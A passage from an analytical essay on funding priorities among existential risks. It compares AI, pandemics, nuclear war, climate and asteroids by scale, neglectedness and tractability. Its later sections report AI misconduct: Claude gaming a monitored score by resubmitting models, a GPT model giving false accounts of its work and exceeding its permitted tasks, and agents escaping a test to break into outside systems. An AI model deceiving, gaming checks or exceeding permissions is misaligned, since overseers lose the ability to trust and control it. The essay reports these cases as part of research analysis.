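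The reply is limited because a donation can have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe even when the risk itself isn't tiny. If the risk is 1% and a billion dollars removes a thousandth of it, the billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a $1,000 share has a one in 100 billion chance. A donor who refuses to act on such chances won't give. But many small contributions to large projects, including a single vote, also have a tiny chance of making the difference, and the donors together may have a reasonable chance of success.

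If one ignores every probability below some cut-off, the result depends on how one divides up time. A risk of one in a million per day looks negligible, but over a century it adds up to about 3.6%. Anyone who uses a cut-off therefore has to apply it to the whole danger over the whole period, and the AI estimates are then too high for most cut-offs to exclude.

### When 1% against 60% matters

Suppose one person puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 1%, and another puts it at 60%. Both count only people alive today, and both are deciding whether a billion dollars would do more good spent on AI or on malaria. The first should choose AI if the money would remove more than one part in 400 of the risk, and the second if it would remove more than one part in 24,000. Both should choose AI if the money would remove a hundredth of the risk, and malaria if it would remove only a millionth.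 Their disagreement about the danger changes the decision only if the share removed lies between one part in 24,000 and one part in 400.

The comparison with another existential risk is slightly different, because preventing one catastrophe helps only if humanity survives the other. Let p be the AI risk and q the rival risk, and suppose that the same money would remove a share a of the first or b of the second. The value of AI work divided by the value of work on the rival is then

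(a / b) × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

Moving from 1% to 60% raises p / (1 − p) from about 0.01 to 1.5, a factor of about 150. The disagreement therefore changes the ranking only if the person at 1% thinks the rival is better by a factor of less than about 150.

| Rival to AI work | If the AI risk is 1% | If the AI risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war at 0.1%, same share removed | AI work is 10 times better | AI work is 1,500 times better |
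| Engineered pandemics at 3%, same share removed | Pandemic work is 3 times better | AI work is nearly 50 times better |
| Engineered pandemics at 3%, share removed 1,000 times larger | Pandemic work is 3,100 times better | Pandemic work is 21 times better |

Knowing who is right about AI would help only in the second row, and even there a donor doesn't need to settle the argument. If the pessimist has about a one in 30 chance of being right, the average estimate for AI reaches 3%, the same as for pandemics. If the chance is one in ten, the average is 6.9% and AI work is more than twice as good as pandemic work, even though the donor still thinks the lower figure is probably right. The optimiser's curse is a reason to be careful about how much weight to give the highest estimate, but the donor only has to decide whether that weight is above or below one in 30.

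In the third row, the choice depends on the share of the risk that money can remove. A better estimate of how dangerous AI is would not change the choice, even if it raised the figure from 1% to 60%.

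## How neglected each problem is now

A donor who can't estimate how much of a risk another billion dollars would remove can still find out how much money is already spent on the problem and how many people work on it. For pandemics, the answer can vary more than a thousandfold depending on what the donor counts.

### The counts

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. "Control" means safeguards that prevent disaster if an AI system is misaligned. It cites Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours describes all of them as researchers, but McAleese's list includes government officials and 20 people at the campaign group Pause AI. McAleese looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn and published work, then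 made an intuitive guess.

Spending is easier to compare across problems. 80,000 Hours' upper estimate for AI alignment and control is $1 billion a year in grants and government funding, excluding what AI companies spend on their own staff.

For pandemics, it puts the world's spending on preventing and controlling outbreaks at about $130 billion in 2024, including $1 billion from philanthropists. Most of this spending would not help against a new engineered disease. Some of it, for example, pays for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Gregory Lewis weighted the spending by its relevance to the worst pandemics and arrived at $1 billion to $10 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks the most useful work probably gets less than $100 million.

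Climate change gets $6 billion to $10 billion a year from philanthropists and roughly $100 billion from governments and grant-makers. Climate finance of all kinds totals $1.6 trillion a year. NASA's budget request for 2024 included about $250 million for planetary defence against asteroids, most of it for one space telescope.

80,000 Hours says that climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics. It receives six to ten times as much philanthropic funding, and about 12 times as much by the broadest totals. But 80,000 Hours also compares the $1.6 trillion, which is everything spent on climate, with the $10 billion, which is only the most relevant spending on pandemics. That makes the ratio 160. The uneven comparison is partly justified, because cutting emissions makes both moderate and extreme warming less likely, while an anthrax vaccine does nothing against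 a new contagious disease. Even so, a ratio of about ten is much easier to defend.

A small budget leaves a problem more neglected when the risk is large, so the last column below divides each budget by Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years.

| Problem | Money per year | What it includes | Money per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Up to $1 billion | Grants and government funding for alignment and control | Up to $0.1 billion |
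| Engineered pandemics | $1 billion to $10 billion | All spending, weighted by relevance to the worst cases | $0.3 billion to $3 billion |
| Climate change | About $100 billion | Grants and government funding | $1 trillion |
| Asteroids and comets | About $0.25 billion | NASA's request for 2024 | $2.5 trillion |

Asteroid defence has the smallest budget in the table, but the largest relative to Ord's estimate of the danger. If the four problems were equally tractable and returns were logarithmic, an extra dollar spent on AI would reduce existential risk the most. That would still be true with the superforecasters' lower estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. Most of the benefit of spending on climate change comes from preventing floods, droughts and famines that would fall far short of ending humanity, so the climate figure doesn't mean that the money is wasted.

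### Whom and what to count

Outsiders can only estimate how many safety staff AI companies employ. When the companies refused to give Parmy Olson figures for her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search public sources such as LinkedIn. It found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, every company except xAI said the estimates were too low, but none gave a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

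At the companies where Glass.ai counted 373 people, McAleese counted only 105, and none at xAI. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Glass.ai included people who secure the systems or keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders paid for finding bugs. Some of that work has little to do with extinction. If all 373 should be counted, McAleese's total rises from 1,100 to about 1,370, and under logarithmic returns another worker is worth about a fifth less than before.

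McAleese's other numbers are uncertain in both directions. He counts ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though one of its members put the technical staff at about 18. He counts 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. University researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety are mostly missing, as are many Chinese groups. One commenter noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the current count might be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean up to 2,200 people. Even that would only halve the estimated value of another worker, a small correction compared with the disagreements about how large the risk from AI is.

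About 135 of the people in McAleese's count work for government bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. They clearly belong in the count, since a donor's money adds to their work. Government spending is harder to classify for nuclear war. A diplomat negotiating an arms treaty is working to reduce the risk, while a factory making warheads may be increasing it, although people who believe in deterrence would disagree.

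Work done for other reasons also counts if it reduces the danger. Someone who installs solar panels for a living lowers emissions whether or not they care about the climate. This makes headcounts misleading. One commenter compared McAleese's figures with the number of people in jobs related to climate change, and another replied that most "green jobs" aren't research jobs. 80,000 Hours similarly compares its figure of 1,000 AI researchers with millions of people working on climate change or global health.

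People often compare safety work with the effort to make AI more powerful, which costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That comparison doesn't measure neglectedness, which depends on how much effort goes into reducing a danger. The spending on AI may still be a reason to think the danger is growing. The commenter who looked at growth rates thought the number of people advancing AI was rising by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the number working on technical safety.

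### What growth does to the value of another dollar

Under logarithmic returns, if a field's funding grows tenfold and nothing else changes, each extra dollar does a tenth as much good. To offset that, scale multiplied by tractability would also have to rise tenfold, for example if the danger turned out to be five times as large and twice as easy to reduce.

AI safety has already grown by more than that. McAleese's figure for 2015 was about 50 people, but he agreed this was too high after a commenter who was around that year said they thought at most 30 were doing research on existential risk from AI. By 2022 he counted 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, and by 2025 the numbers were 600 and 500.

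The number of AI safety researchers has grown 20-fold, from 30 to 600. Suppose that in 2015 somebody correctly judged another researcher to be 50 times as valuable in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. If nothing else had changed, that growth would have reduced the advantage to 2.5 times. That person might still be right to prefer AI safety, but couldn't justify the preference by repeating the argument from 2015.

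The field's recent growth rate is uncertain. McAleese's two totals imply growth of 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, but he included more organisations the second time, so some of the increase may come from a better search. The curve he fitted to the technical field gives 21% a year. That is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size and so overcounted people in the early years.

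Training fellowships in AI safety expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. Many will not find jobs in it, partly because there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. Grant-makers are even scarcer. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide how to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and some promising projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Another good grant-maker could therefore be very valuable, even though another dollar or junior researcher is worth less than before.

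More money may be coming too. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's stock-market listing and one man's pledge to donate his equity. A listing makes it easier for employees to sell shares, and some may give the proceeds to AI safety, but one pledge is very weak evidence of how much they will give.

On Ord's estimates, the scale of the problem hasn't grown enough to make up for all this. 80,000 Hours points out that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, for the time until human-level AI fell from 50 years to five after 2020, which makes the work more urgent. But when Ord reviewed his estimates in 2024, he didn't think the risk from AI had changed by anything close to a factor of ten, and it couldn't have risen tenfold from one in ten without making catastrophe certain. Someone who shares his estimates and thinks another researcher is as valuable now as in 2015 must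 believe the problem has become far more tractable. That is possible, since researchers can now experiment on systems that didn't exist then.

### The fall in nuclear funding

Nuclear risk, by contrast, has become more neglected. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. By early 2024 it had left the field, and Ord described a collapse in which experts had to find other careers. If other donors didn't fill the gap, the field had 55% of its former budget, and an extra dollar would do about 1.8 times as much good as before. Ord also thought the risk had risen, which would make an extra dollar even more valuable.

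These calculations treat private money as separate from what governments spend. If governments spent 20 times as much as private donors on equally useful work, MacArthur's departure would cut the total by only about 2%, and the value of another dollar would hardly change. But the two kinds of money probably aren't interchangeable. Ord credits privately funded groups with helping to persuade the American government to pursue New START, the arms treaty with Russia, and a government is unlikely to pay people to lobby it.

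When a field's funding collapses, it also loses experts. Rebuilding a research group may take years, so the first new donor after a collapse could find fewer good projects to fund than they would expect from the budget. A donor who paid to keep the remaining groups open might do better than one who waited for the field to become even more neglected.

### Spending that hasn't happened yet

Other people will have time to work on a future danger before it arrives. Suppose the number of people working in AI safety, 1,100 in 2025, grows by 21% a year, and what matters is the total work done from 2026 until the danger arrives. That total will be about 4,900 person-years if the danger arrives after three years and about 36,000 if it arrives after ten. Under logarithmic returns, one more person-year is worth about seven times as much in the three-year case as in the ten-year case. If the number of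 people grows by 40% a year instead, the ratio is 16.

People who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore consider the field more neglected than people who expect it later do, even if both groups agree on how many people work in it today. Those who expect it soon also have to choose projects that can produce results in time, which rules out some research that a ten-year schedule would allow.

A donor who expects much more money to arrive later has a reason to spend now on things that later money can't buy, such as training the people who will supervise a larger field. Funding an experiment now is worth much less if somebody else will fund it next year anyway. The timing hardly matters for asteroids, because a large impact is about as likely in one decade as in another.

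### Attention and money

A subject can be in the news every day while few people work on it. Covid was the biggest pandemic in a century, yet Ord found that spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. Nuclear war returned to the headlines after Russia invaded Ukraine, around the time private funding for preventing it collapsed. Attention is therefore best treated as a separate resource, since it may not bring money or people.

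Critics of the talk about AI and extinction think it uses up limited attention that present harms need. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that playing down existing harms as less important than hypothetical ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention. Richards and colleagues, whose comparison with Pascal's wager came up earlier, suggested that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it.

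That mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from it which topics would lose attention. Worry about extinction might displace news unrelated to AI, or it might make people more interested in everything AI does, including its present harms.

Events in 2023, when public concern about extinction rose sharply, only partly support the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses (his successor revoked it in January 2025). Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, although a bill may never become law. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and only one with harms to democracy, fairness and human rights. The organisers said that existing international and national processes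 were a better place to deal with those harms.

Grants to groups that work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. Its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. This is decent evidence against a sudden loss of funding, but foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. General interest in AI also rose after ChatGPT came out, so the groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

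Google search data support the same conclusion. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 that controls for general interest in AI, interest in extinction mostly had no clear effect on interest in present harms or the people who campaign against them. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Other events could have affected several of these searches at once, so the model can't establish cause and effect.

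Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three preregistered online surveys, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants also worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

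This is good evidence that worry about one kind of risk doesn't simply push out worry about the other. But the experiment measured what people said after reading a few headlines, not the effect of months of news coverage. And although people can worry about several problems at once, a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a few weeks left in its session has to choose among them. A senator could be equally worried about biased algorithms and extinction but have time to push only one bill.

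Whether concern about extinction takes money from work on present harms depends on where the money for AI safety would otherwise have gone. Well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on pandemics, global health and farm animals. If it spent less on AI safety, the money would more likely go to one of those causes than to a campaign against biased algorithms.

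## Whether extra effort reduces the risk

A small budget is a reason to work on a problem only if more work would reduce the problem. Remedies differ greatly in how much they achieve, even among those meant to prevent deaths in the same country. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States and adjusted them to make them comparable. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved.

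| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2.8 million |

The measures ranged from ones that saved more money than they cost to ones that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median toxin control cost about 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham then calculated that spending the same money better across 185 of the measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Graham called the loss "statistical murder". The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) objected in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that some of this money did not exist. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said the calculation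 had treated just 20 of the 185 as completely unused. It must therefore have counted spending on at least 59 measures that no agency required, and a government could not redirect that money to something else, such as vaccinations, because nobody was spending it.

Tengs answered that, according to experts she had interviewed, some of the measures might have been in partial use anyway. Heinzerling found this implausible, since firms have little reason to pay for expensive controls that mainly benefit other people. Her argument is stronger, but she couldn't say how much to lower the 60,000 figure, because Tengs and Graham hadn't published their assumptions for each measure. In any case, more than half of the possible gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could come from moving the EPA's own spending around. Tengs denied that the work was a study of regulation.

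The criticism does much less to weaken the finding that remedies vary. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency ever adopted, so regulators had already rejected or ignored the worst ideas. Nobody has yet sorted the remedies for a new danger, so people working on one may choose a remedy that achieves almost nothing.

Some of the variation is only disagreement between analysts. The list included two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass factories, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, and Heinzerling says both were for the same measure. A 20-fold difference between two remedies may therefore mean little. The method also treated longer life as the only benefit and discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year. Both choices make preventing cancers that appear decades after exposure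 look less worthwhile.

### Asteroids

The search for asteroids shows that a small risk can be well worth reducing. Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across by 2008, and according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the agency was close to that goal by 2009. Newberry's working draft *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) estimates that the search had cost about $600 million in total and had tracked over 95% of asteroids that size. The estimated chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across would hit the Earth in the next century fell from one in 5,000 before the search to about one in 120,000 afterwards.

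The telescopes didn't move any asteroids. They showed that the large ones astronomers had found were not going to hit, and *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) suggests that one could call this part of the risk "retired". The search could save lives only if it found an asteroid on course for the Earth and people managed to do something about it. Newberry therefore calculates

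cost per life saved = C / (P × D × A),

where C is the cost of the search, P is the chance of an impact, D is the number of deaths it would cause and A is the chance that a warning would prevent them. With C at $600 million, P at one in 5,000, D at 1.9 billion and A at 5%, a life costs about $31,600. That is about nine times the $3,500 or so that Newberry gives as the price of saving a life through the most effective charities, but far below the $9 million or so at which government programmes often value a life.

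The 5% is a placeholder, because nobody has ever had to stop a real impact. If a warning gave people a 50% chance of preventing the deaths, the cost would be about $3,200 per life, which is slightly better than those charities. So the value of the telescopes depends heavily on how well people can prevent deaths once they have a warning.

Finding the remaining large asteroids is much less cost-effective. Newberry assumes that another $1.2 billion would find them and remove the rest of the risk, at $75,000 per life saved. But this leaves out the chance that a warning would fail to help. If a warning has the same 5% chance of helping as before, the cost is about $1.5 million per life, nearly 50 times the figure for the original search.

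How much risk remains also depends on how many large asteroids are still missing. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) says more than 95% have been found, *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) says 88%, and *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024) says 87% to 95%. If the missing asteroids are as likely to hit Earth as the others were before anyone tracked them, the remaining risk is one in 100,000 if 95% have been found and one in 42,000 if 88% have. Finding the rest is more than twice as valuable in the second case.

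Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* collects official estimates of the average number of deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes. In 2003 NASA projected about 150 for 2008. In 2010 the National Research Council estimated 91, and a scientist's 2012 presentation suggested 64. The actual number is zero in nearly every year, and the average comes from very rare disasters.

Astronomers are now looking for objects more than 140 metres across, which can destroy a city or devastate a region. They have found between 38% and just over 55% of them, depending on the estimate. At the current rate, reaching 90% would take another 30 years, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. NASA is building a space telescope to speed this up, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*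 (2025) reports that funding constraints raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The telescope may still be worth the money, but mainly for protecting cities and regions, since an object of 140 metres can't end humanity.

### Problems whose difficulty nobody knows

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have left to find, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the work needed to make fusion power cheap or a superintelligence safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt's model for the Global Priorities Project, mentioned earlier as a basis for Ord's spending shares, is meant for such problems of unknown difficulty. It suits cases where no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty.

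As before, the threshold lies somewhere between x and y dollars, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it. On a logarithmic scale, the whole range has width ln(y/x). The next dollar after z dollars covers a width of ln((z + 1)/z), which is very close to 1/z. Before anyone starts work, the chance that this particular dollar will be the one that solves the problem is therefore

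1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

People who have already spent z dollars and failed know something more, because the threshold can't be below z. They can cut the range down to the part between z and y, and the chance that the next dollar succeeds rises to

1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

If a problem may be impossible to solve, people comparing problems also have to multiply by the chance that it can be solved, and each failure lowers that chance. The table uses a range from $1 million to $1 billion.

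| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next $1 million solves a solvable problem | The same, if the problem had a 50% chance of being impossible at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| $100 million | 0.43% | 0.11% |
| $900 million | 1.1% | 0.016% |

The middle column rises at the end only because a billion dollars is certain to be enough in the model. Somebody who had seen $900 million spent without success would be more likely to suspect that the problem was impossible, and in the last column the chance keeps falling. A donor who doesn't know how hard a problem is should therefore consider carefully whether it can be solved at all, especially as failures add up.

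Thomas Kwa uses similar reasoning in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* to put a limit on how much tractability can vary. He starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on most problems that have a solution, including proving a famous mathematical conjecture or starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost completely solved by one doubling, and such problems are rarely also large and neglected. Most problems worth considering therefore lie within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

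Kwa's limit applies to doubling the size of a whole field, so individual remedies can still differ by far more than 100-fold, as the 1995 comparison showed. But the limit makes some claims harder to believe, such as the claim that a million dollars would remove 1,000 times as large a share of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk. If Kwa is right, tractability can explain at most a factor of 100, so pandemic work would also have to be at least ten times as neglected as AI work, which it isn't according to the budgets in the previous section.

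Both arguments assume that each doubling of spending is worth about as much as the last, which is false when people know roughly what a solution costs. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of a Covid vaccine early in the pandemic. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Below such a threshold, each extra dollar does more than the last, and a donor who sees that little has been spent may badly overestimate what a small gift can do.

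Kwa's exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation, may apply to AI. Another commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said it saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the alignment problem. If the institute is right, technical alignment research could be far outside Kwa's range. That would help explain why Yudkowsky and Soares would rather stop companies from building a superintelligence than try to make one safe.

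### What recent work on AI has achieved

The institute's pessimism is about systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can test their ability to correct bad behaviour in current ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned this correction work to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic AI model. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and obeying harmful requests. For each one, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

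Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* measured success by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the retraining closed. The results ranged from 26% to 96%, with an average of 85% for deception. The best methods also improved scores on tests that Claude had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but they couldn't test their ideas and improve them. On deception, their proposals closed 20% of the gap on average. Claude's score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so the optimiser's curse applies, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's best method on deception beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

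A smaller experiment is more relevant to future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. If weaker systems can reliably correct stronger ones, alignment work might keep up as AI advances. However, this was only one run, and Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

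A monitor caught Claude cheating in 39 of the project's 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score. Fixing one failure can make another worse. The researchers checked for damage to general ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

OpenAI had a worse result in September 2026, when internal tests led it to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Training had improved its persistence, however. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had become less likely to give up when a task was hard.

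Training failed to prevent this fault, but testing caught it, and OpenAI kept the model from the public. Withholding a model doesn't remove all the danger. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tests can also miss serious faults. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. However, it also found that one of the underlying faults, biased reasoning, had become less common over time.

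Neither Anthropic's success nor OpenAI's failure shows how much another billion dollars would lower the chance of extinction. Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures, and a catastrophe might come from one that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose the AI risk is 10% and a new method halves one kind of misbehaviour in the systems companies actually use. The method lowers the risk by one percentage point if that misbehaviour accounts for a fifth of the danger, but by only 0.05 points if it accounts for a hundredth. The experiments help us estimate how much a method reduces misbehaviour, but not how much of the danger that misbehaviour accounts for.

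GPT-6.1 Astra is equally weak evidence that extra effort doesn't reduce the risk. A model that exceeds its permissions isn't necessarily trying to take power from humanity, and one bad model doesn't show that the problem has no solution. OpenAI says it will look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

### When well-meant work makes matters worse

Some work increases the danger it is supposed to reduce. Even asteroid defence has this problem, because anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it. Newberry left out a detailed discussion of deflection partly to avoid spreading dangerous information. The natural risk from large asteroids is now so low that even perfect deflection technology would do more harm than good if it created more than a one in 120,000 chance per century of an equally bad deliberate impact.

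One worry about work on AI risk is that it could give false reassurance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment of a new system, even if they weren't trying to sabotage the work. Releasing a very powerful system to see whether it is aligned would be unsafe, so people have to judge from indirect tests. When developers train AI systems doing this research to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

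Mistakes can also have a common cause. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a one in 3,000 chance of passing all five. If the tests share a blind spot, and any system that passes one passes them all, the chance is still 20%. Wrongly assuming independence would therefore understate the danger about 600-fold. AI researchers built from the same model are especially likely to share blind spots.

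Useful research can raise the risk if it makes a company too confident. Suppose the next system has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a cautious company has a 50% chance of releasing it. The chance of a dangerous release is then 5%. Now suppose research lowers the chance of misalignment to 8%, but the encouraging results make the company certain to release the system. The chance of a dangerous release rises to 8%.

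Chen and colleagues partly address the danger of false reassurance by giving Claude a task with fixed tests and hidden questions, where errors are easier to catch. That makes their results more trustworthy, but people still have to decide what they can infer from a good score about a system much more capable than the ones in the experiment. The danger is a reason to fund independent checks that use different methods, but only a weak reason to stop looking for fixes.

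A second worry is that alignment research speeds up dangerous capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of how this could happen. OpenAI held back a more capable model because it misbehaved, so a method that corrected the misbehaviour would let the company sell that model, and the income could pay for a stronger successor. Automated research could have the same effect. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities are generally easier to measure than alignment, so tools that learn by trial and error may speed up progress on capabilities more than on alignment.

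One reply is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their products reliable and to automate their research, so most of this would happen without safety researchers. This is plausible for work that customers will pay for. If so, a donor who funds that work may be paying for something a company would have done anyway, which lowers both the harm and the benefit of the donation. Research on detecting deception or containing a misaligned system seems less likely to speed anything up, though it could still make companies more willing to build dangerous systems.

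Another reply is that a small speed-up can be worth accepting. Suppose each month before dangerous AI arrives lets people remove 1% of the risk. A project that removes 3% is then worth doing if it brings the danger forward by one month, but not if it brings it forward by four. People who think extra time is very valuable, perhaps because governments could use it to agree on limits, will reject projects that others support. Neither side has good measurements of how much a particular piece of safety research speeds up AI, so this argument gives stronger grounds for rejecting particular projects than for rejecting the whole field.

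Work on policy can backfire too. A commenter on Kwa's post reported that the grant-maker Luke Muehlhauser thought almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If the possible harm and the possible good are the same size, the expected value of such a project is zero. This is true whether the AI risk is 1% or 60%, because a higher risk increases both equally.
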